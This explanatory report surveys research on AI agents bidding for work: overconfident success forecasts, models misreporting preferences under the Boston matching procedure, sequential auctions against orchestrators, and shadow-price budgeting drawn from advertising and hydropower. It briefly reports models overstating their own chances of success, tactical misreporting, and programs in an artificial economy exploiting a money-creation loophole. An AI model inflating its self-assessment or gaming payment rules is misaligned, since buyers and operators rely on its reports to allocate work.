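The weakest model was the most overconfident. This is especially harmful in an auction, because small models are also cheap and would win on price anyway. On one task, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, yet both forecast an 88 percent chance of success. With equal forecasts, the cheaper model would win the task and fail. On another task the forecasts were useful. Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18 percent and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96 percent and succeeded 29 times.

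A model's stated chances of success can be far too high and still help to rank tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. The researchers removed unsuitable problems, leaving 87. The model's average stated chance on these was 61.7 percent, but it solved only 9 (10.3 percent). Still, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 percent of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70.

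The selection probably inflated the overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model predicts it can solve will include many it misjudged. An auction selects in a similar way, since the lowest bid tends to come from the service with the most optimistic estimate. Economists call the resulting loss the winner's curse.

Models estimate their chances of success more accurately when answering questions than when carrying out long tasks. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, compared with 0.149 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.105 for a human tester (lower is better). The score partly reflects how many answers are right, and the comparison rests on 200 questions and one person, but it suggests that newer models can be better calibrated.

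Forecasts of resource use are still poor, and they err in different directions. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents systematically underestimated their token use and that their forecasts correlated only modestly with actual use. For *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long tasks would take them, and most of the forecasts were too long. A company that charges for both tokens and machine time couldn't correct such bids by applying the same factor to both forecasts.

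### Do models report honestly when honesty pays?

A well-calibrated service might misreport even when the rules make honesty its best strategy, as people often do. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets without prices. Five agents, such as job seekers, each ranked five potential partners, such as companies, and a fixed procedure then matched the two sides. The researchers ran each combination of procedure, setting and preferences 100 times.

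In a procedure called deferred acceptance, job seekers apply to companies in the order of their lists, and each company provisionally keeps its best applicant so far. A job seeker can't gain by submitting a false list. In the two sets of preferences that were compared with an earlier experiment on people, the models submitted their true lists 95 percent of the time on average, against about 55 percent for the people. When job seekers instead took turns choosing in random order, where lying also gains them nothing, the models were honest 99 to 100 percent of the time.

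The models often misreported under the Boston procedure, which rewards tactical lists because it finalises each acceptance at once, and those that did often got a better partner. Other behaviour didn't fit the theory. Top trading cycles, a more complicated procedure in which participants swap priorities, also makes honest reporting the best strategy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's honesty rates under it were mostly between 70 and 90 percent. GPT-5.2 misreported more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same.

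The experiment supports the assumption that models mostly respond to incentives as the theory predicts, at least under simple rules. However, the markets were small, and the researchers ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting off. Because the prompt gave the agents their true preferences, the experiment also doesn't test whether they can work out their own valuations, which a bidder for a programming task has to do.

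### Correcting stated confidence before it counts

If models' estimates of their own performance are wrong in consistent ways, an operator can correct them before comparing bids. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system that does this. A planning model splits a question into steps, and each candidate model states its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can do a step. A separate calibrator adjusts this confidence using the results of many earlier tests on similar tasks. The system raises the adjusted confidence to a power of at most 1, which reduces differences between confidences near 1, then subtracts a penalty based on price and speed. The model with the highest result gets the step.

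The calibrator reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, where 0 is perfect. The gap fell from 0.222 to 0.023 for xAI's grok-4-1-fast-reasoning and from 0.182 to 0.100 for Qwen3-VL, which handles images as well as text.

The next table compares accuracy when a single model does everything, when models bid with their raw confidence, and when they bid with corrected confidence. Each benchmark had its own pair of models.

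| Benchmark | Models bidding | Single model | Raw bids | Corrected bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | grok-4-1, gpt-oss-20b | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, qwen3-14b | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | grok-4-1, gpt-5-mini | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | Qwen3-VL-Thinking, grok-4-1-fast-vision | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
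| MathVision (mathematics with images) | Qwen3-VL-Thinking, grok-4-1-fast-vision | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

Bidding with raw confidence did worse than the single model on four of the five benchmarks, and correcting the confidence reversed this on all four. The size of the gains is less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. The MMLU-Pro figure comes from a version that learned from the correct answers during the test, and without them the score was 70.7 percent. On SciCode the gain over a single model was negligible, which the researchers attribute to a calibrator trained on competitive programming instead of scientific code.

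Agora's models don't make or receive payments, and the operator does all the calculations. The system resembles a central router that collects an estimate from each worker and discounts it according to that worker's record.

### Who would hold the record?

Buyers of human work use penalties, deposits and reputation to deal with bidders who promise too much. The same methods could compensate for models' poor self-assessment.

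A scoring rule pays a service according to the accuracy of its forecast. For example, a buyer could pay 1 minus the squared gap between the stated chance and the result. A service with a true chance of 80 percent earns 0.84 on average if it says 80 and about 0.82 if it says 95. A service that could tell exactly which tasks it would solve would earn 1 every time. The rule rewards better self-assessment, but a model's self-assessment improves only if someone uses the results to train it. Early work suggests that such training can succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training agents on the actual outcomes of their tasks, which made their confidence during a task a more reliable early signal of the result. That signal would help a service abandon a job it is likely to fail, but it comes too late for the bid, which the service makes before starting.

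Under escrow, a service deposits money with a third party and loses it if the work fails, so the deposit acts like the $2 penalty in the break-even formula. Escrow drives out overconfident services only slowly when their errors are moderate. The service that claimed 95 percent instead of 80 lost about 1.2 cents per auction, so it would take about 160 auctions to lose $2. Someone also has to judge whether the work succeeded. *MarketBench* uses a test suite for this, but many jobs have none, and models are imperfect judges. Suvarna and colleagues had GLM-5.2 choose the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task. At least one attempt was correct on 85.0 percent of the tasks, but GLM-5.2 picked a correct one on 64.6 percent.

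Fradkin and Krishnan favour a scoring auction, in which the buyer weighs each bidder's price against its quality score. The score would combine how well the bidder's past forecasts matched results, its reputation on similar tasks, and how often an independent checker accepted its work. They note that central routers already use this information informally. With such a record, a buyer could treat one service's stated 80 percent chance of success as 60 percent and another's as 85 percent.

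Each buyer sees only the jobs it hands out, so the marketplace operator or an independent checker serving many buyers would have the most complete record. This record would have to include the type, forecast, cost and result of each task for every service. A reader commenting on the blog post adds that each version of a model would need a separate entry, since models change often and an old record may mislead. The record-keeper doesn't need to know how the services work internally or follow the whole job, but it can compare all the bidders, so it does part of a central integrator's work in choosing workers.

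## Do AI agents that bid for work do better than agents under an orchestrator?

Models are poor at estimating their own chances of success when a buyer asks them, but they might learn to bid well from what their bids earn or lose. A sequential auction provides this feedback on jobs with several steps. An agent buys the current state of a job, such as a question plus the evidence so far, improves it, and sells it to the next agent. The agent that finishes the job collects the reward, and the payments between agents pass part of it back to those who helped earlier. Several teams tested such auctions with language models in 2026, but most compared the bidders with a single agent doing the whole job, and few compared them with agents under an orchestrator.

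### Reselling a half-finished job

Suppose a client pays 10 for a correct answer to a research question. Searching for documents costs 1, analysing them costs 2, and writing the answer costs 1. Several agents bid for each step, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Competition leaves each winner a profit of 1.

| Step | Winner's bid | Cost of the work | Winner's income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
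| Search | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Analysis | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Writing | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The bids are set in reverse order, starting with the writer, which does the last step. The writer expects 10 from the client and spends 1, so the analysed documents are worth 9 to it, and it bids 8. An analyst that has seen such work sell for 8, and spends 2 doing it, can pay up to 6 for the raw documents, and it bids 5. The searcher bases its own bid on that 5 and pays 3 to whoever runs the market. The client's 10 therefore covers 4 in costs, 3 in profits and the searcher's payment of 3.

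Each agent needs to know only its own cost and what its product is likely to sell for. Suppose a careless analyst costs 1 instead of 2, but a writer can turn its work into a correct answer only 60 percent of the time. The writer then expects to receive 6 instead of 10, so it bids only 4 for the analysis. The careless analyst can't bid more than 3 for the documents without losing money, so it loses to the careful analyst's bid of 5. Neither analyst has to see the finished answer, because the price the writer offers reflects the chance that the answer will be correct.

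Bidding also determines the order of the steps. A writing agent can bid on a question before any evidence has been gathered, but its estimated chance of success is then low, so a search agent will usually outbid it. In the auction for tests and a manual, by contrast, the company had divided the job before bidding began.

### From the bucket brigade to a theorem

The computer scientist John Holland proposed this chain of payments in the 1980s and called it the bucket brigade. In his classifier systems, simple rules bid for the right to act, and each winner paid its bid to the winners of the previous step. These systems never linked rules into long chains that solved interesting problems. Baum's 1996 paper *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* proposed an alternative, the Hayek machine, in which the market price of using a program comes to estimate the reward that will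 follow.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, traced Holland's difficulty to unclear ownership. Many of his rules act at once and share the reward, so a rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if it does harm. In their Hayek machine, one program at a time instead buys the whole problem. Following Miller and Drexler's work on agoric computing, they required that everything have an owner, that trades be voluntary, and that whatever one program pays, another receive. Rich programs produce mutated copies of themselves, and programs that lose their starting capital disappear. The economy learned to copy almost any random stack of 200 coloured blocks, while competing methods managed at most 8 blocks.

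The researchers also tested the effects of breaking their own rules. When they picked winners at random, with odds proportional to the bids, the programs never solved puzzles with more than six blocks. When money could be created without solving puzzles, the programs learned to exploit that. When money left the economy too quickly, it collapsed, leaving nearly random programs.

The early schemes had no proof that agents seeking their own profit would solve the whole problem well. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gives such a proof for second-price auctions. An agent's honest bid is the best total still achievable if it acts now. In the research example, the honest winning bids would be 6, 7 and 9. If every agent bids this way, the highest bidder at each step is the right one to act, and Chang and colleagues proved that no agent gains by bidding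 differently.

The proof requires every agent to have a twin with the same abilities. In a second-price auction the buyer pays the second-highest bid, but the seller should receive the highest, and twins make the two equal. Without a twin, an agent can bid 100 for something worth 2 to it and pay only the next bidder's offer. The inflated bid misleads every seller earlier in the chain, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble. In their simulation of a row of positions with a reward only at the far end, agents without twins failed to find the direct route. The theorem shows that honest bidding is stable once agents have reached it, but not that agents who start out knowing nothing will learn it.

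### When a step has only one buyer

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, most of them at Google, point out that if two identical agents compete, the winner pays the full value of what it buys. It earns nothing, so it has no reason to take part. An owner also wouldn't clone its own agent to compete with it. The researchers therefore asked how much competition a chain needs.

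A lack of competition at one step can stop the whole job. If only one agent could write the answer in the research example, it could win with a bid just above 0. The analyst would then spend 2 on work that would sell for almost nothing, so it wouldn't bid. The searcher wouldn't bid either, and a job with a possible gain of 6 would never start.

The researchers reproduced this collapse in a simulated translation market. Each agent translated between one pair of languages at its own cost, and a text that reached the right language earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, but going through Spanish cost $0.02. With one agent per language pair, first-price auctions broke down, starting at the end of the chain. Upstream agents received almost nothing, could not cover their costs and dropped out, which left other agents without rivals. The operator could keep sellers in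 the market by paying them the highest bid while charging buyers the second-highest, but it then had to cover the difference, which reached $0.88 for texts in Spanish.

With modest competition, the market found a $0.04 route from French to Korean without subsidies. The researchers created this competition by adding agents whose costs were up to 50 percent above or below those of the original agents. Two of the four bidding methods they tried still did badly with two agents per language pair, but all of them worked with four. If a company's release had to pass through the only service with access to its build machine, the company would be back in the single-buyer case at that step.

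### Bidders against a single agent

Gemp and colleagues then ran the auction with language models. The models did the work, and a small neural network in each agent chose the bids. This network estimated the value of the current state from what earlier purchases had brought in, then decided what fraction of that value to bid. In the most successful training method, Mirror Descent, the network lowered this fraction after each win and raised it after each loss.

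The news test used 1,000 invented corporate scandals so that models could not answer from memory. Four kinds of publisher each held a separate set of documents, and two agents competed to search each set, one told to look for exact names and the other to search broadly. A sales agent wrote the final answer. One question gives a critic's social media name and asks for a risk figure. Answering it requires finding the chief executive's name in the critic's post, then the company and a study number in a news report, and then the figure in the study.

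A second test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two of ten paragraphs. Ten agents each read one paragraph, and three other agents could answer the question. The baseline in both tests was a single agent that had access to every source and alternated between reasoning and searching.

| Method | News: correct | News: cost (cents) | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: cost (cents) |
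|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| One agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |
| Market, Mirror Descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |

Every agent in the markets used the cheaper model, Flash-Lite. On the news questions, the market with Mirror Descent scored 25 points higher than a single Flash-Lite agent, at about three times the cost. It came within about 5 points of the stronger model at a tenth of that model's cost. On HotpotQA, it only tied the single Flash-Lite agent, at about eight times the cost.

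Nearly all of the HotpotQA cost came from a central assessor that was not part of the bidding. Before each auction, this assessor, itself a language model, read the question and the evidence so far and rated each agent's usefulness from 0 to 10. The bidding networks received this rating instead of the text. The assessor cost about 0.325 cents per question, while the agents' own work cost 0.019 cents, less than half the single agent's cost. In the news test, the assessor was also instructed that the sales agent should wait until the evidence was complete, so that part of the plan did not come from the bidding.

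The comparison also favours the market because the market's score comes from the last 100 tasks of a training run, after its bidders had learned from many similar questions, while the single agent worked from instructions alone. Some of the gain may also come from search technique. The search engine tripled a document's score when it contained a name or number from the query, and this helped the agents told to use exact names.

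Bidding adds overhead in other designs too. Zhou and colleagues' system, which corrects models' stated confidence before comparing them, adds one query for every pairing of a step with an eligible model. A job with six steps and five eligible models per step needs 30 such queries before the work begins. An orchestrator that already has information about the models could avoid most of these queries.

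In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) let the set of agents change. Each agent consists of a prompt, a condition for when to act, a bid and a balance of money. Agents whose conditions fit the current state compete, and the highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the previous winner and collects any reward. Agents also pay rent. Those whose balance falls below zero disappear, and new agents with corrected prompts replace them. Rich agents produce variations of themselves. A new agent's bid starts just above its rivals' bids so that it gets at least one trial. The Kempner Institute at Harvard, which supported the work, reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the groups had between 10 and 17 agents.

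Qi and colleagues tested agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a set of competition problems called MATH. Training raised the agents' score from 15.9 percent to a mean of 43.9 percent, and the best run reached the headline figure of 57.0 percent. A single agent that could attempt each problem in full scored 51.9 percent, but that is an officially reported score for the model, which Qi and colleagues did not measure under the same conditions. The agents' low starting score is partly due to a limit of about 128 tokens on their answers. Training clearly improved the agents, but a typical run didn't make them better than one unrestricted agent.

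The results on financial questions are stronger. Agents that each had only one of four tools answered questions about company filings. Their mean score was 52.5 percent and their best run scored 65.0 percent, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45.0 percent. On research-level science questions, the mean was 8.5 percent and the best run 20.0 percent, compared with a mean of 1.8 percent for a rival method that evolves complete agents. Because the best runs scored so far above the mean, a single run is a poor guide to what a company could expect.

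### Bids against a planner or a rota

Gemp and colleagues tested their auction on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Three agents competed to write a solution, three to check it and three to repair it, and a submitter could end the work by outbidding the others. The work therefore continued only while some agent valued another step more than the submitter valued handing in the current answer. They compared the auction with a prompted model that read the problem, the solution and the checker's comments, and decided whether to repair or finish. This model is closer to an orchestrator than a single agent is, because a single agent has no others to direct.

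| Method | Correct | Repairs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 69.2% | 0 |
| Always one repair | 70.5% | 1 |
| Always two repairs | 71.8% | 2 |
| Prompted orchestrator | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The auction beat the orchestrator by 2.2 points, a small but statistically significant lead when both methods face the same problems. However, the auction had value estimates trained on similar problems, while the orchestrator had only its instructions and could not choose among the competing solvers.

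*Why Coase needs Hayek*, an unreviewed post on the blog Strange Loop Canon by *MarketBench* co-author Krishnan, compares a market with a full orchestrator. Krishnan wrote the 15 tasks himself, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In one arrangement, a strong model worked alone. In another, the strong model was the orchestrator. It split each task among three workers, criticised their answers and had them revised. In the market, three models bid for each task, a judge scored the answer, and another model could try if the first one failed.

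| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| Strong model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Hub with three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The hub cost four times as much as the market and scored lower. But the market's higher average came from the reasoning tasks, where it scored 7.1, against 5.2 for the hub and 5.1 for the strong model alone. Much of that gap came from one probability problem whose answer, 10/33, only the market runs found. If the three kinds of task count equally, the averages on the other ten tasks were about 7.3 for the market, 7.5 for the hub and 8.3 for the strong model alone.

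On coding tasks, the market often sent work to the wrong model, and 4 of its 15 runs ended without any model taking the job. The strong model working alone did best on coding, which Krishnan attributes to the need to keep track of the whole program. The hub did best on a task that divided into cleaning up three separate parts of a program. He concludes that markets do better when a second independent attempt is worth more than a coherent plan, but warns that the sample is small.

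An orchestrator could also have gained the benefit of a second attempt by giving a failed problem to a different model, so the experiment compares retries with planning as much as it compares bidding with central assignment. The larger live test by Fradkin and Krishnan couldn't separate the effect of bidding from that of a central router either.

Gemp and colleagues describe another design, *Markets, not planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2026). Contractors bid for tasks by stating their costs and can subcontract parts of a task in further auctions. One model estimates the value of the work for everyone, so bidders don't have to forecast their own success, but valuation remains centralized.

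Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, compared bidding with ways of choosing the next agent without bids. They trained three agents, a logger, a miner and a smith, to make an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft. At each turn every agent bids a number between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acts. The bid determines how much credit for later rewards the agent keeps in training and how much it passes to the agent that acted before it, and no money changes hands.

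Suppose three agents act in turn with winning bids of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the game then gives a reward of 10. The last agent passes 80 percent back to the middle agent and keeps a credit of 2. The middle agent passes back 60 percent of its 8 and keeps 3.2. The first agent keeps half of its 4.8, and the system discards the other 2.4 because no agent acted earlier. A higher bid makes an agent more likely to act but leaves it a smaller share, as in an auction with payments.

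Xu and colleagues kept the agents' skills fixed after training and changed only how the next agent to act was chosen. Agents that bid earned an average reward of 41.5 over 32 game worlds, compared with 23.8 when they took turns in a fixed order. The average was 20.9 with AgentNet, in which agents learn where to pass work, and 25.4 with Graph-of-Agents, which selects and connects agents through a graph. The standard errors are between 4 and 6 points, so bidding's lead is large enough to take seriously.

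The test favours bidding, though, because the agents learned their skills while bids determined who acted, so a fixed order put them in situations they had rarely practised. Training agents with a fixed order from the start didn't help, as they reached only about 15. The test also didn't include a central orchestrator that sees the whole game and learns from the same rewards, which is the comparison an organisation would need to choose between bidding and an orchestrator.

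### Prices, variety or training?

In the news test, the bidders' learning method made a bigger difference than switching from one agent to a market. With the same agents, model and auction, Mirror Descent reached 73.4 percent, while a standard trial-and-error method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), reached 40.0 percent, below the single agent. PPO compares each result with the agent's average past profit. As rivals learn to bid more, an agent that raises its bid and still loses earns nothing, and PPO then pushes it to bid less the next time.

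Xu and colleagues separated the training of bids from the training of skills in the pickaxe task. The table gives the average reward for each combination.

| | Untrained skills | Trained skills |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained bids | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Trained bids | 21.5 | 41.5 |

Training the bids added 6 points when the agents' skills were untrained and 14 points when they were trained. The larger gain is plausible because choosing the right agent matters more when the agents are good at different things. To train the bids, Xu and colleagues restored the game to an earlier turn, let the runner-up act instead of the winner, and trained towards whichever bid led to more reward. This works in a simulator, but a company can't replay a customer's job to find out what another agent would have done.

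The auction's own contribution looks smaller in *Economy of Minds*. On the financial questions, removing the auction lowered the mean from 52.5 to 48.0 percent, still above the single agent's 45.0. The mean fell to 26.0 percent when Qi and colleagues stopped replacing failed agents with corrected versions, and to 33.5 percent when they stopped copying successful agents. The bids also carry little information about the task at hand, because each agent's bid is fixed when it joins. Among the agents whose conditions fit, the one with the highest bid acts, as on a priority list. Payments stop during testing, so the system uses the priority list that training produced. Payments did matter during training, because an agent's balance determined whether it survived.

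Variety among models explains more of the gains where nobody trained the bidders. Krishnan credits the market's success on reasoning tasks to different models trying the same problem, much as he and Fradkin did for *MarketBench*. Variety explains less in the news test, where the agents all used Flash-Lite and differed only in their instructions and documents. Adding identical agents can also help. When Xu and colleagues went from 3 agents to 12 by adding exact copies, the share of game worlds in which the team made a stone pickaxe at least once in three tries rose from about 69 to 94 percent.

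In the trained systems, bids appear to be valuable largely because they assign credit. When a chain of agents earns one reward at the end, resale payments divide the credit among them without an overseer. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the bids with random numbers when sharing out credit, while still letting bids choose who acted. The average reward fell from about 42 to 31, so the bids did carry information about which steps had helped. Agents that received random credit still did about twice as well as those trained to take turns.

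None of these experiments compared bidders with a central orchestrator that had the same agents and the same training. Chang and colleagues came closest, in a small computer game with two rooms. They prepared three skills, one for opening a door and two for reaching different goals. In one version, a single network learned to choose among the skills. In the other, each skill had a bidder and a twin bidder that learned in an auction. The auction version learned the first task in fewer attempts and adapted much faster when the reward moved from one goal to the other. The single network had to change more of its weights to adapt, which Chang and colleagues regard as suggestive evidence that separate bidders can adjust one decision without disturbing the rest. Their result comes from a game with only three skills to choose from.

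## Can prices carry tradeoffs from one episode of work to the next?

The trained bidders in these experiments carried their experience from job to job in the weights of a neural network. A bounded service stops when its task ends, and the next service may start without any record of earlier decisions. Suppose a service turns down a job on Monday to save hours for a better one on Thursday. A service that starts on Tuesday without knowing why those hours were saved may spend them on the first job that comes along. The company could pass on a full history of its decisions, or only the number of hours left and the shadow price of an hour.

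### Six hours for three episodes

Suppose a company has 6 hours of processor time for three episodes of work. One offer arrives in each episode, and the service on duty must take the whole job or refuse it.

| Episode | Hours needed | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 3.00 |

If each service takes any job that fits, the jobs in episodes 1 and 2 use all 6 hours and earn 15. The service in episode 3 then has to refuse a job worth 12.

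Now suppose the company stores a price of 2.50 per hour, and each service refuses any job worth less than its charge. The job in episode 1 is worth 8 and would cost 10, so the service refuses it. The other two jobs are worth more than their charges of 5 and 10, so the services accept them. Together they use exactly 6 hours and earn 19, the most any plan can earn. The service in episode 1 saves its hours without knowing what jobs will come later.

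Any price between 2 and 3 has the same effect. If services could do part of a job, an extra hour would go to the job in episode 1 and add 2 to the total, while losing an hour would shorten the job in episode 3 and reduce the total by 3. A price below 2 returns the total to 15. A price slightly above 3 is worse, because the services then do only the job in episode 2, for a total of 7.

A company that can see all the offers in advance can search for the right price before work begins. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for batches of mathematics questions that shared a token budget. Its program adjusts one price until the planned tokens fit the budget, and drops questions that would need too many tokens for their value. When tokens were scarce, it achieved up to three times the accuracy of an equal split. *ZEBRA* (2026) searches the same way to divide a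 budget among the phases of a job before any phase starts. Offers that arrive one at a time need a different method.

### Learning the price from experience

Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, study a rule that starts with a guess and corrects it after every offer. It resembles the price update in dual decomposition, but here each decision is final, so the price has to improve while the work goes on. The rule compares each request with a target, which is the budget divided by the number of episodes:

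new price = old price + step × (hours requested − target), with zero as the lowest price allowed.

In the example, the target is 2 hours, and the table starts from a price of 0 with a step of 0.6. After episode 3, the company gets another 6 hours and the same three offers come again.

| Run | Episode | Price | What the service does | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Takes the 4-hour job | 1.2 |
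| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | Takes the 2-hour job | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 | Wants 4 hours, but none are left | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 | Refuses the 4-hour job | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | Takes the 2-hour job | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.2 | Takes the 4-hour job | 2.4 |

The first run earns 15 and the second earns 19, with only the price carried from one run to the next. The second run ends at the price it started from, so every later run with these offers also earns 19.

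The rule counts the 4 hours that the service requested in episode 3 but couldn't get. If the company recorded only hours spent, the price would fall back to 0 after episode 3, and every run would earn 15.

### What the rule guarantees

Regret is the gap between what the best plan would have earned with hindsight and what the rule earns. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni prove that over T offers the expected regret is at most

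C₁ + C₂ × step × T + C₃ / step,

where the three constants don't depend on T. The middle term covers the swings that a large step causes, and the last term covers the slow start that a small step causes. A step proportional to 1/√T balances the two, and regret then grows no faster than √T. Four times as many offers at most double the bound on the total loss, so the loss per offer halves. No method can guarantee slower growth in general.

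This guarantee assumes that the offers are independent draws from one distribution, which can be unknown. A service must see an offer's value and cost before deciding, and both must have upper limits. The budget must grow in proportion to the number of offers, and the company must know roughly how many to expect. Jobs can be all-or-nothing, because the loss from not being able to divide them stays bounded as the number of offers grows.

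Offers are rarely that regular, but the rule tolerates some patterns. Demand can differ between mornings and evenings, for example, as long as the daily cycle repeats many times. If something distorts a limited number of offers, regret grows in proportion to that number. But Balseiro and colleagues show that if the distribution undergoes even one lasting change, every method can have regret proportional to T.

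Suppose a company has 50 hours and expects 100 one-hour offers. The first 50 are worth 1 each. The other 50 will be worth either 3 each or nothing, and no early offer reveals which. If the services take 17 of the early offers, they earn 34 less than the best plan if the later offers are worth 3 each, and 33 less if they are worth nothing. Taking more early offers increases the first loss, and taking fewer increases the second. With ten times as many offers and hours, the loss is ten times as large.

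Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, call this the "spend-or-save" dilemma. They avoid it by comparing a method only with strategies that stay close to a spending plan. If the total spent under each strategy never differs from the plan by more than D hours, regret against the best of them depends on D and the number of strategies, but not on the number of offers. The proof assumes that services see each offer before deciding, that they can accept part of a job, and that value per hour is limited. In the three-episode example, an even plan would have spent 2, 4 and 6 hours by the end of each episode. The best strategy would have spent 0, 2 and 6, so it is never more than 2 hours from the plan.

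Even with no assumptions about arrivals, the original rule guarantees a share of the best possible total in the long run. The share depends on the ratio of the largest job to the average budget per episode. If jobs take up to 4 hours and the budget averages 2 hours per episode, the share is one half, and no method can guarantee more without further assumptions.

### Advertising budgets and model calls

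Advertisers use such rules to make a budget last. Websites auction advertising slots as each visitor arrives, and an advertiser's software bids in a long series of these auctions. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) describes how a bidder that offers the full value of each slot until its money runs out misses later slots that may be better bargains.

In a second-price auction, an advertiser that values a slot at v and wins it pays the highest rival bid d and gains v − d. If each dollar of the budget has a shadow price of μ, winning is worthwhile when v − d is more than μd, or when d is less than v/(1 + μ). The advertiser therefore bids v/(1 + μ). At a shadow price of 1, it bids 10 cents for a slot worth 20 cents to it. After each auction, μ rises if the payment was above the target and falls if it was below. Updating μ requires only the advertiser's own payment, not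 the rivals' bids.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, apply the idea to a router that assigns tasks to language models. The cost of a call is uncertain until the model finishes its answer, and one long answer can use up the money meant for later tasks. For each model, the router calculates

score = estimated chance of success − price × (cautious cost estimate / budget for this task).

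Suppose a strong model has a 90 percent chance of success and might cost 3 cents, a weak one has a 60 percent chance and might cost half a cent, and the task's budget is 2 cents. At a price of 0.1, the strong model scores 0.75 and the weak one 0.575, so the router picks the strong model. At a price of 0.3, the scores are 0.45 and 0.525, so it picks the weak one. The price rises after a call that costs more than its allowance and falls after one that costs less.

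At the tightest budgets Qin and colleagues tested, their router solved an average of 216 problems from a mathematics benchmark, more than twice as many as the best rival method. In another comparison, it solved 682 programming problems for $0.81, and a commercial router in its default mode solved 623 for $22.86. But the $0.81 covers only the test phase, while the $22.86 covers a complete run. The router also learns which models suit which tasks and how long their answers may run, so these results don't isolate the price's contribution.

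### The value of stored water

Hydropower operators were passing prices from one period to the next on a large scale long before anyone did it with language models. An operator with a reservoir can release water now, which saves fuel at other power plants, or keep it for a time when power may be more expensive. *Application of Stochastic Dual DP and Extensions to Hydrothermal Scheduling* (Pereira, Campodónico and Kelman, 1999) explains that customers may face power cuts if the operator uses the water before a drought, and that the reservoir may overflow and waste water if the operator saves it before heavy rain.

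Suppose a reservoir holds two units of water, and each can replace gas power costing $60 today. The next season is equally likely to be wet or dry. In a wet season the reservoir fills anyway, so stored water adds nothing. In a dry season, the first stored unit would replace diesel power costing $140, and the second would replace gas power costing $90. Keeping the first unit is therefore worth $70 on average and keeping the second adds $45, so the operator should keep one unit and release the other today. These averages are water values, the shadow prices of stored water.

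In this example the water value depends on how much water is left, so operators need a curve instead of a single number. For each reservoir level, they estimate the expected cost of running the power system in all later seasons, and the slope of this curve is the water value. Planners can calculate the curve backwards from the last season, but each added reservoir multiplies the work. In an example from Pereira and colleagues, planners distinguish 20 levels of storage and 20 levels of recent inflow at each plant, so one plant has 400 combinations and five plants have about 10 trillion.

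Pereira and Pinto (1991), in *Multi-stage stochastic optimization applied to energy planning*, found a way to avoid listing the combinations. When a computer solves one season's problem from a given reservoir level, it gets the cost and the water value at that level. These two numbers define a straight line that touches the curve at that level and never rises above it. The highest line at each level approximates the curve, and adding lines improves the approximation. Pereira and Pinto used the method to schedule a system of 39 reservoirs. By 1999, planners had applied it in several countries in South and Central America, and in the United States, New Zealand, Spain and Norway.

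Almost 90 percent of Norway's electricity comes from hydropower, and its producers use water values to set their selling prices. According to the Norwegian energy regulator, in NVE's *Water values* (2025), a value that is too low encourages consumption and may empty the reservoirs before winter ends, leading to very high prices and rationing. A value that is too high makes power expensive in winter and leaves too much water in spring, when operators must release some without generating power.

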